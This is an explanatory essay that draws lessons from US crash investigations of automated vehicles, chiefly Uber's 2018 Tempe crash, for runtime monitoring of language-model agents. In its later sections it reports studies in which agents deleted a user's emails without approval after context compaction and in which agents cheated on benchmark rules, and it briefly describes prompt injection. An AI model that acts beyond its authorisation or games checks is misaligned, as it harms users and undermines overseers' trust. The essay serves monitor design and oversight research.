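# What automated-vehicle crash investigations reveal about runtime monitoring of AI agents

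## Crash investigations, automated vehicles and language-model agents

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and can warn someone, block an action, pause the system or trigger a fallback. Engineers fit monitors to machines that they cannot prove safe in advance. Automated vehicles are such machines. They steer and brake using software that learned from examples to recognise what is on the road, and the software is sometimes wrong. A newer case is the language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop in which it reads observations, reasons and issues tool calls. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a command, sending a message or editing a file.

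When an automated vehicle kills someone in the United States, a federal agency may analyze the vehicle's data and publish its findings. These can show, at intervals of a fraction of a second, what the vehicle had detected, which warnings sounded and where the supervising human was looking. Designers of language-model agents have to make many of the same decisions that the vehicle engineers got wrong in those cases, such as what to measure and when to raise an alarm. How much they can learn from the crashes depends on what the investigators set out to record and how much a car and an agent have in common.

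### Who investigates, and what they publish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles.

The NTSB dates from 1967 and has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1974. It chooses which highway crashes to investigate, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations to the regulators, manufacturers or states that could prevent a repeat. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, it leaves criminal matters to the police and the FBI and tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. It does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. The board prints this rule about civil suits at the front of each major report, including *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System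 and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

That protection presumably helps when the company under investigation holds the data, as it usually does. The NTSB therefore invites manufacturers and operators to join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their technical staff. Uber gave investigators the test car's recordings and a playback of what its sensors had registered. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a 2016 briefing for members of Congress, warns that a party may try to sway the outcome and that the board cannot easily do without expertise that only the party has. The board's main safeguard is to base its conclusions on its own staff's analysis.

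The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Department of Transportation agencies must respond within 90 days, but they may decline. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, about 82 percent of the board's recommendations historically led to improvements that it found acceptable. According to the same briefing, the NTSB deliberately does not consider costs and benefits when it drafts a recommendation, so anyone who applies one to another technology has to weigh them for that technology.

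Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order companies to hand over information and, where it finds a safety defect, act to have the vehicles repaired or taken off the road. Its staff review complaints and other data for signs of a defect and may then open an inquiry, which can be a defect petition, preliminary evaluation, recall query or engineering analysis (NHTSA, *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*). In September 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

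NHTSA and the NTSB sometimes investigate the same problem. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of driverless Waymo cars that had failed to remain stopped for school buses, and the NTSB began its own investigation. On December 10 Waymo filed a software recall for 3,067 vehicles. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed, and this kind of recall does not require a trip to a garage.

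An NTSB report reconstructs one crash, or a pair of similar ones, at length. Its public docket contains the specialists' factual reports, data tables and, where the board has held a hearing, transcripts of sworn testimony. The report's factual chapters are more useful for studying monitoring than the finding of probable cause, because a one-sentence cause leaves out the sequence of detections and withheld alarms. A recall filing is much shorter, and the manufacturer writes the description of the defect, but that description can still be exact. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars would stop for the bus and then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it disclosed that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Both defects were in how the car responded to a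 hazard it had detected.

The third kind of document is a short crash report that companies must file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which dates from 2021. The order covers crashes in which the automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Companies have five days after learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. They must also report lesser crashes involving the most automated vehicles. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, with strong warnings. Companies do not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. They may also ask the agency to keep the narrative of the crash confidential. The maker of a privately owned car may never hear about a crash. Of the 35 reports that Ford filed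 between July 2021 and December 2025, only two list the car's own data link as the source, and in one of those the driver had also told the company.

Public records of these kinds are good evidence of how a failure can happen. They are poor evidence of how often it does.

### Who is driving

SAE International, the engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for monitoring. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which requires no human intervention while the car stays inside its permitted area.

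A vehicle's automation level describes how the driver and the system are meant to divide the work of driving, but the division can differ in practice. Uber's test vehicle had an ADS designed to drive its route without help. Because the system was still in development, Uber put an operator behind the wheel and told her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. Her job was very nearly that of a Level 2 driver. Ford's BlueCruise, by contrast, is Level 2 by design, although it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes in which vehicles using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles.

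The steps from detecting reflected light to applying the brakes are easiest to follow in Uber's automated driving system, which NTSB investigators described stage by stage.

The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar unit, which measures distance by timing the return of laser light. The software combined their readings, began to track each object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, for anything unknown, "other". It then gave most kinds of object a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle, and combined that goal with the object's tracking history (its stored past positions) to predict possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the planning stage changed the car's speed or course, and the controls carried out the new plan. The system then repeated the cycle with new readings.

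Each stage accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. If the second stage assigns a wrong label, the plan that reaches the brakes therefore still looks ordinary.

Some cars have an "end-to-end" design instead of separate stages, with a single neural network turning sensor data directly into driving commands. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used this design in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a simulation study. They point out that engineers can watch each module of a modular system as it runs, whereas a monitor for a single network can react only to the network's commands.

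### How an agent acts

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server. A program that surrounds the model, often called a scaffold, sends the model the request and a description of the tools it may use. The model generates text that works through the problem, then a tool call, such as a command to list the largest folders. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model reads everything again and generates the next step. After a few rounds, the model may issue a command to delete a folder named "old_backup", although nothing in the loop guarantees that the folder is an old backup.

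An agent resembles the driving pipeline at both ends, since reading a result is a kind of sensing and a tool call is an action with effects outside the machine. Any classifying, predicting and planning in between happens inside one model, as in an end-to-end car, with no fixed interface where an engineer could measure it. Unlike the car, the agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a monitor can read this text. The text is useful evidence, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the action.

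### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can go in any of five places in a car or an agent. The vehicle examples below come from the systems described by the NTSB and by Terrosi and colleagues.

| What the monitor watches | In a vehicle | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fault checks on the sensors; after a sensor error Uber's system could disengage and sound an alert | Scans of web pages, files and messages for corrupted data or planted instructions |
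| Internal state | Ford's score, from 0 to 5, for confidence in an object that camera and radar have detected | The probabilities that the model gives its own words, its written reasoning, or patterns in its internal activity |
| Proposed actions | A separate system that brakes if the controller's next move would lead to a collision | A gate that holds a tool call until a rule, a second model or a person approves it |
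| Outcomes | An automatic crash notice to the manufacturer, which the NTSB wants NHTSA to require | Tests, comparisons of files before and after, complaints from the systems that the agent touched |
| The human | A camera that follows the driver's gaze | A log of how long a reviewer spends on each approval and how often the answer is no |

Monitoring inputs leaves the most time to intervene but gives the least evidence of whether harm will follow, and monitoring outcomes does the reverse. In a car, an outcome monitor detects a collision only after it has happened, so it mostly helps prevent later collisions. With an AI agent, the harm may still be reversible when the monitor detects it, since a deleted folder can sometimes be recovered.

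Designers must choose a monitor's data as well as its position. If a monitor relies on the same data as the system it watches, misleading data will tend to fool both, so Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor a lidar that the driving network did not use, and call this good practice. The obvious monitor for an agent, a second language model that reads the first one's transcript, has no separate source of data. If the transcript gives a folder's name but not its contents, both models have only the name.

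The study's main result is that a monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's would-be crashes that it prevents, depends on the controller and so can change when the controller improves. The accident rate is the rate of would-be crashes multiplied by (1 − coverage). Engineers would like to measure these two factors separately, but coverage measured with one controller may not hold for another. In an invented example, a controller would crash 100 times in a given distance, and its monitor prevents 90 of those crashes, which leaves 10. Further training reduces the would-be crashes to 40, but mostly by removing the kinds that the monitor handled well, so the monitor now prevents only 28. The car then crashes 12 times in the same distance, two more than before, even though the controller has improved.

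Terrosi and colleagues trained a simulated driver in steps, recorded its runs up to each crash and replayed them with the monitor switched on. They found that a better driver could make the monitor less effective, and that a step of training could make the driver's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. The simulated car was primitive and the study involved no language model, but the arithmetic is not specific to driving. A developer who puts a new model into an existing agent cannot assume that the monitor coverage measured with the old model still holds.

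Public data also cannot show the coverage of real cars, because calculating it requires a count of the crashes that did not happen. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to widen its standing order to include reports of near misses and successful automated interventions, saying they would add to the burden on companies.

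### The case for comparing them

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who had served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, made an early version of the case around 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that language models and driving systems both work by statistical guessing, whether of the next word or the next steering input, and so she expects them to have similar problems. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at another time of day, perhaps because the sun has moved, and a language model may answer differently when someone reorders the words of a question.

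Her cases are more persuasive than her premise. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and stopped in the intersection, where that car hit it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected correct lidar data that would have prevented the crash.

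Shared statistical methods do not explain much of this. Much of Uber's system consisted of rules written by people, such as which goals to assign to which objects and how long to wait before braking, and engineers could have written other rules around the same neural networks. Cummings also held that language models cannot tell whether their own estimates are good enough. That claim was about the models of 2023, and one can measure whether a given model's confidence is informative. A better reason for the comparison is that in both cars and agents, a learned component produces outputs of uneven quality, somebody has set a threshold for acting on doubt, a person has the job of catching what the machine misses, and the system needs a fallback for when neither machine nor person is sure. Systems arranged this way can fail in the same way even where their components have little in common.

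One of her contrasts is also out of date. She wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense", while a self-driving car "can kill you". That was fair for a chatbot that could only display text, but a model that can issue tool calls can directly affect other systems.

### Where cars and agents differ

Speed is the most obvious difference between cars and agents, and it makes the agent designer's job easier. At 72 miles per hour a car covers about 105 feet every second, and in Tempe 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection of the pedestrian and the impact. Stopping a car can also cause problems. IEEE Spectrum's essay describes 20 Cruise vehicles that lost contact with their operations centre and jammed the surrounding streets. The agent on the server can usually wait an hour for an answer with almost no harm. It can also move the folder instead of deleting it, or try the command on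 a copy first. Its designer can therefore use slow, careful checks that would be useless in a car. But an agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave things worse than if it had finished, and one that defends a network against an attack has to act quickly.

A car is easier to monitor than a language-model agent because its range of possible actions is narrower. It can steer, accelerate and brake, and the harm to avoid is nearly always a collision, which a fairly simple device can predict from distance and speed. Terrosi and colleagues could therefore define a failure of their controller as any action that would result in a crash. A delete command can't be defined as a failure in the same way, because whether it does harm depends on what the files contain and what their owner wanted. A monitor that can judge this may have to be a language model itself, and it would then lack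 the simplicity that makes an ideal safety monitor easier to verify than the system it monitors.

Designers can recover some of that simplicity by narrowing what the agent is able to do. The Uber car's software would engage only on routes the company had mapped, but the ban on driving in heavy rain or snow relied on the operator to observe it. Agents have both kinds of limits. A read-only password blocks changes whatever the model tries to do, while an instruction not to delete anything works only if the model follows it.

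Automated vehicles and agents also act on different kinds of evidence. A lidar return is light reflected from the surface of an object, while most of what an agent reads is text that somebody wrote, which may be mistaken or intended to steer the agent. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will obey them. Nobody was trying to deceive the car in Tempe or either of the two Fords, so these crash reports are no help with hostile inputs, and the designer of an agent has to turn to computer security for that.

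Failures also differ in how easily people notice them. A crash is obvious, so the standing order can rely on simple triggers such as an airbag deployment or a hospital visit. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, months may pass before anyone looks for it. But an agent leaves a much better record than a car does, provided its developer keeps it. In one of the two Ford crashes, the module that ran the partial automation saved only two seconds of data from before the impact, at five readings a second. An agent's entire input is text, which takes little space to store, so an investigator can give the same model the same input again and see what it does.

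## How to read a crash record: Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car's sensors had reported no fault. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the software tracked her from then on but never braked hard to avoid her.

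Uber's recordings let investigators work out why. The NTSB published the last ten seconds as a table, and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a specialist's factual report from the public docket, sets out the rules the software followed. The condensed version of the table below lists only changes, so each label and prediction stands until a later row replaces it. Radar supplied the first label and lidar all the others.

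| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
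| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time. No row shows the system labeling her a pedestrian or predicting that she would cross.

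### Why each new label erased her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its tracking history, but whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using the history. The woman had been walking steadily for several seconds, but each time the software relabeled her, it predicted her path as if she had only just appeared.

When an object had no tracking history, the software predicted its movement from its label. The software assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Under either assumption, the pedestrian would stay to one side of the car, out of its path.

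When a label did last, the software began to build up a history again, but too little to help. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label "vehicle" had lasted for 0.3 seconds. The software combined that short history with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted travel along the left lane. It did the same with "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds.

Labelling her correctly might not have saved her either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if it labelled the person a pedestrian continuously, and it could not keep any label for much more than a second. The rules described in the NTSB report cover what the software predicted for pedestrians, not how it recognised them, so they don't support the agency's statement that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there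 was no crosswalk. The table doesn't explain why the software used lidar data to classify her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. A reader should distinguish the data from the interpretation, even when the same agency published both.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, cites Tempe as a case in which the system "repeatedly misclassified" the pedestrian. This summary is accurate, but it leaves out why the misclassification was so dangerous and suggests that Uber needed a better classifier. Any classifier will switch between labels for some objects, and a woman pushing a bicycle at night is a likely one. The changing labels were so dangerous because Uber had programmed the system to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the rule so that the system kept those positions, and added crossing midblock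 to the goals the system could predict for a pedestrian.

### One second of waiting

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as "other" and located her partly in the car's lane. It treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. The plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

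Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking with a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator that action suppression had begun.

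After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

These rules worked badly together. By definition, the permitted braking could not prevent a crash in an emergency, and one second later the car would be about 20 metres closer to the hazard. The car could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased by then or the software had found a way around it. If the emergency persisted, only the operator could prevent the crash, and nothing prompted her until it was too late to act.

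According to the NTSB's report, the system alerted the safety driver at the end of the one-second period in which it suppressed braking. Press accounts were unclear about this timing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the system suppressed braking "while simultaneously alerting" the safety driver. Someone who relied on that article would conclude that the driver had ignored a warning.

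Uber added the delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a mailing-list post written before the final report, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2019) dismissed the wish to spare an executive a bumpy test ride, but pointed out that a car which brakes where no human would is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's record gives this concern some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

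The board accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake to make a crash less severe, because together they removed protection that nothing else replaced. Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in needless hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph on a city road.

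### When braking had to begin

A timeline is much more informative when it includes a deadline. All the inputs to the following calculation come from the NTSB's report, but the calculation itself does not.

At 44 mph the car travelled 19.7 metres a second. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its cap of 7 m/s². During that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6) = 25.3 metres. Braking from the remaining 14.8 m/s at a steady 7 m/s² takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.6 metres. The car therefore needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at 44 mph.

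So within its own limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of her. The figure is probably nearer 2.2, because the car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn. Stopping completely is also a stricter test than avoiding the collision, since slowing down gives a walking person more time to get clear.

The deadline depends on the limits as much as on the road, as the same method shows with other values.

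| Braking | Distance to stop from 44 mph | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits at the time: 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s² with the jerk limit Uber adopted later, 20 m/s³ | 31 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.92 g at once, the braking that police judged possible there | 21 m | 1.1 s |

Action suppression, the emergency logic's one-second delay, was a bad design, but by this measure the car could not have stopped in time even without it. The emergency logic recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds after the deadline. If the car had started braking at that moment within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the later jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, which might have made a great difference to her. An alert at 1.2 seconds would have left the operator a tenth of a second to begin full braking.

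The road's dimensions suggest that the software could have predicted the collision about 3.9 seconds before impact, almost two seconds before the deadline. It could have done so from the woman's positions alone, regardless of how it classified her. At 5.6 seconds, she was about 10 feet from the median. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median by the NTSB's measurements. She had therefore walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At the same pace, she would walk another 22 feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds, crossing the left lane and reaching about 9 feet into the car's lane just as the car arrived. In a later simulation on the crash data, Uber's revised software began braking even earlier than 3.9 seconds before impact.

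Ladkin had noticed the same gap. He wrote that because relabelling wiped an object's trajectory, the system could have no rule for avoiding a moving object on a collision course regardless of what it was. But a car that followed such a rule and braked 3.9 seconds out would brake very often, because many people walk towards a lane and stop at its edge to let a car pass.

A cruder monitor could count how many times a tracked object's label had changed, without predicting anything. By 2.1 seconds before impact, the table records changes at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, plus "several" between 3.8 and 2.7. If "several" means at least three, the count had reached at least six. An alarm set to fire at the third change would have fired between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, in time for the car to stop. If Uber had also applied its one-second delay after this alarm, braking would have begun in time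 only if the third change came more than 3.1 seconds before impact, and the table isn't precise enough to show whether it did.

A monitor has to count label changes over several seconds. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so a monitor that compared each reading only with the one before would have found nothing wrong at the deadline. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes this weakness in the usual metrics for image classifiers, which score each frame separately. The paper cites Tempe as a failure to classify the pedestrian consistently. It proposes writing requirements such as consistent classification in a formal language, which could let a program check them across frames.

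The label count has two limitations. First, the counter would have had to recognise that the radar's "vehicle" and the lidar's "other" were the same object, but Uber's software treated the lidar detection as new. Second, and more importantly, the table follows one object on one night, so it cannot show how often the software relabels a harmless bush or parked van three times. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company could have found out.

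### The operator and the company

The car also had a human operator monitoring it, and an inward-facing camera recorded where she looked. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

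The safety operator last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, for 5 seconds. She looked down just before the radar first detected the pedestrian and looked up just after the software identified an emergency, so she was looking away for nearly all the time in which braking could have prevented the crash.

The safety driver told investigators that she had been paying attention to the car's tablet. The tablet's log contains no input from her in the last 19 minutes of the trip. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

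The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. That estimate looks cautious, because the board appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time at 0.92 g from the time to impact. A braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one at constant speed, so full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact would in principle have stopped the car in time.

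Visual Expert accepts almost all of the NTSB report but concludes that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian, and that prosecutors should not have charged the operator. The evidence on visibility does not rule out this view. In a test after the crash, a police officer could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet, but he was driving towards her at 5 mph and looking for her. The test shows that nothing hid the pedestrian, but not how soon an unwarned driver at 44 mph would have noticed her. Even so, the operator was not watching the road, and a driver who was would have had a chance to avoid the crash.

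The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in vigilance that sets in when a machine usually performs well. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

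Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing midblock, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software did not include crossing midblock among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed every operator but seldom checked the video, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) draws on an earlier study of the organisation, which also describes pressure to deliver a working system and so much road data that Uber was slower to learn from it.

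It is fair to blame both the operator and Uber. The operator broke a rule she knew and was not doing the one job the design left to her. Uber had made a single unsupervised person the main defence against a hazard it had foreseen. The pedestrian would probably have lived if either failure had been avoided. Ryan et al. note that prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, while the operator faced charges. Uber's failures are more useful to someone designing a monitor, because they existed before the trip began and the company could have corrected them.

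### A procedure for reading a failure record

The same way of reading works for other records, including an agent's logs. It has four steps.

1. Build the timeline from the logs, with a row for each change. Leave explanations out of it, and check testimony and press accounts against it.
2. For each component, mark the first row at which it held enough information to prevent the harm.
3. Find the rule or step that discarded or delayed that information.
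4. Work out the last moment at which intervening would have helped. Then ask which monitor would have fired before that moment, and how often it would fire when nothing was wrong.

Agents can lose their history much as Uber's software did. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the scaffold usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an instruction. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user said so. The scaffold compacted the text once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent was then prompted to go on by a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any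 deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The model had the necessary instruction from the user's first request, but 75 of the 100 summaries omitted it, including those in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. The omissions do not explain every deletion, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction.

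The inbox agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model, but stronger models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026) had frontier agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, since each summary was written from the previous one and nothing restored a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, so the problem may shrink as models improve. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 37 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6 percent of the requirements for what to build.

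Their study also shows why reading a record starts with the timeline. Some agents cheated, and some summaries had lost the rules against cheating, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started.

This lesson from Tempe applies well to AI agents because, in both systems, one step replaces a record with a shorter one and later steps treat the replacement as complete. Uber's rule discarded the history every time the label changed, but an agent's summary keeps an instruction in some sessions and loses it in others, so the agent's designer has to measure the loss over many runs. The repairs are also similar. Uber began keeping past positions when the label changed, and Wang and colleagues stored the user's constraints separately and attached them to each summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of them.

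The inbox experiment also gives a rough answer to the fourth step. The last useful moment is just before the first delete command. A monitor could compare each summary with the user's original instructions and raise an alarm if one is missing. In these 100 sessions it would have raised 75 alarms, always before any deletion. A deletion followed in 28 of those sessions and not in the other 47. The monitor would have missed two sessions in which the agent deleted emails even though the summary still contained the instruction. In a car, 47 needless emergency stops would be intolerable. Here, the system could respond to an alarm by putting one sentence back into the summary, which takes almost no effort. But in 13 sessions the agent ignored a repeated instruction, so the delete command also needs its own check.

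## Choosing uncertainty signals for a language-model agent

An uncertainty signal is any quantity meant to rise when a system is likely to be wrong. One example is the number of label changes, which a monitor could have counted in Tempe. The designer of a language-model agent can choose from several such signals, but all of them can stay low when the system has lost the data that would have exposed its mistake. NHTSA is investigating a possible case of this in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system that relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road.

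### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to recognise when something such as glare or dust had degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had identified nine crashes by March 18, 2026, one of them fatal. In those it had reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or raised no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

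The same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. If the agency finds a defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel will consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and the updated software. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla for the confidence value that triggers each alert and for counts of the software's hits, misses and false alarms. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Memo Granting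 IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions, including the one about confidence values. The case was still open at that point, and the agency had not found a defect.

Glare is a hard problem for software like FSD, which has no other type of sensor to compare with the cameras. The software presumably has to work from images that the glare has spoiled. A washed-out image may show no more sign of a stopped car than an image of an empty road does.

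Agents have a similar problem when a tool fails without reporting an error. Suppose an agent lists the contents of a folder that its account has no permission to read. If the tool returns an empty list, the agent receives exactly the text it would receive for an empty folder, and no signal computed from the model can distinguish the two cases. The designer has to fix this by making the tool return an explicit error. Applying this part of the lesson to agents requires no experiment, because it follows from the inputs being identical.

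### How to judge a signal

To test a signal, researchers record its value on many runs whose outcomes they know. They usually measure how well it separates successes from failures with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

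Calibration is a separate property, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group the runs by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

An agent's confidence reports can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If an agent succeeds on 35 percent of its tasks and reports 35 percent confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a monitor cannot use the reports to tell which runs are more likely to fail. If another agent reports 90 percent before every success and 80 percent before every failure, its reports are badly calibrated but separate the runs perfectly, and a designer with records of past outcomes can rescale them. A weak ranking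 is much harder to repair, so AUROC is the better first test of a signal.

### Token probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A designer can turn these probabilities into an uncertainty signal in several ways. One is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the generated tokens, which rises when the model assigned those tokens low probability. A designer can also measure how widely the probability was spread across the possible tokens at each position.

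The model already computes token probabilities as it generates text, so using them takes almost no extra computation, although the full distributions are not available for closed models. They measure uncertainty about wording, which can be a poor guide to whether an action is correct. A model may split its probability between "remove" and "delete" when either word would lead to the same action, then put nearly all of it on a wrong folder name that appeared earlier in the text.

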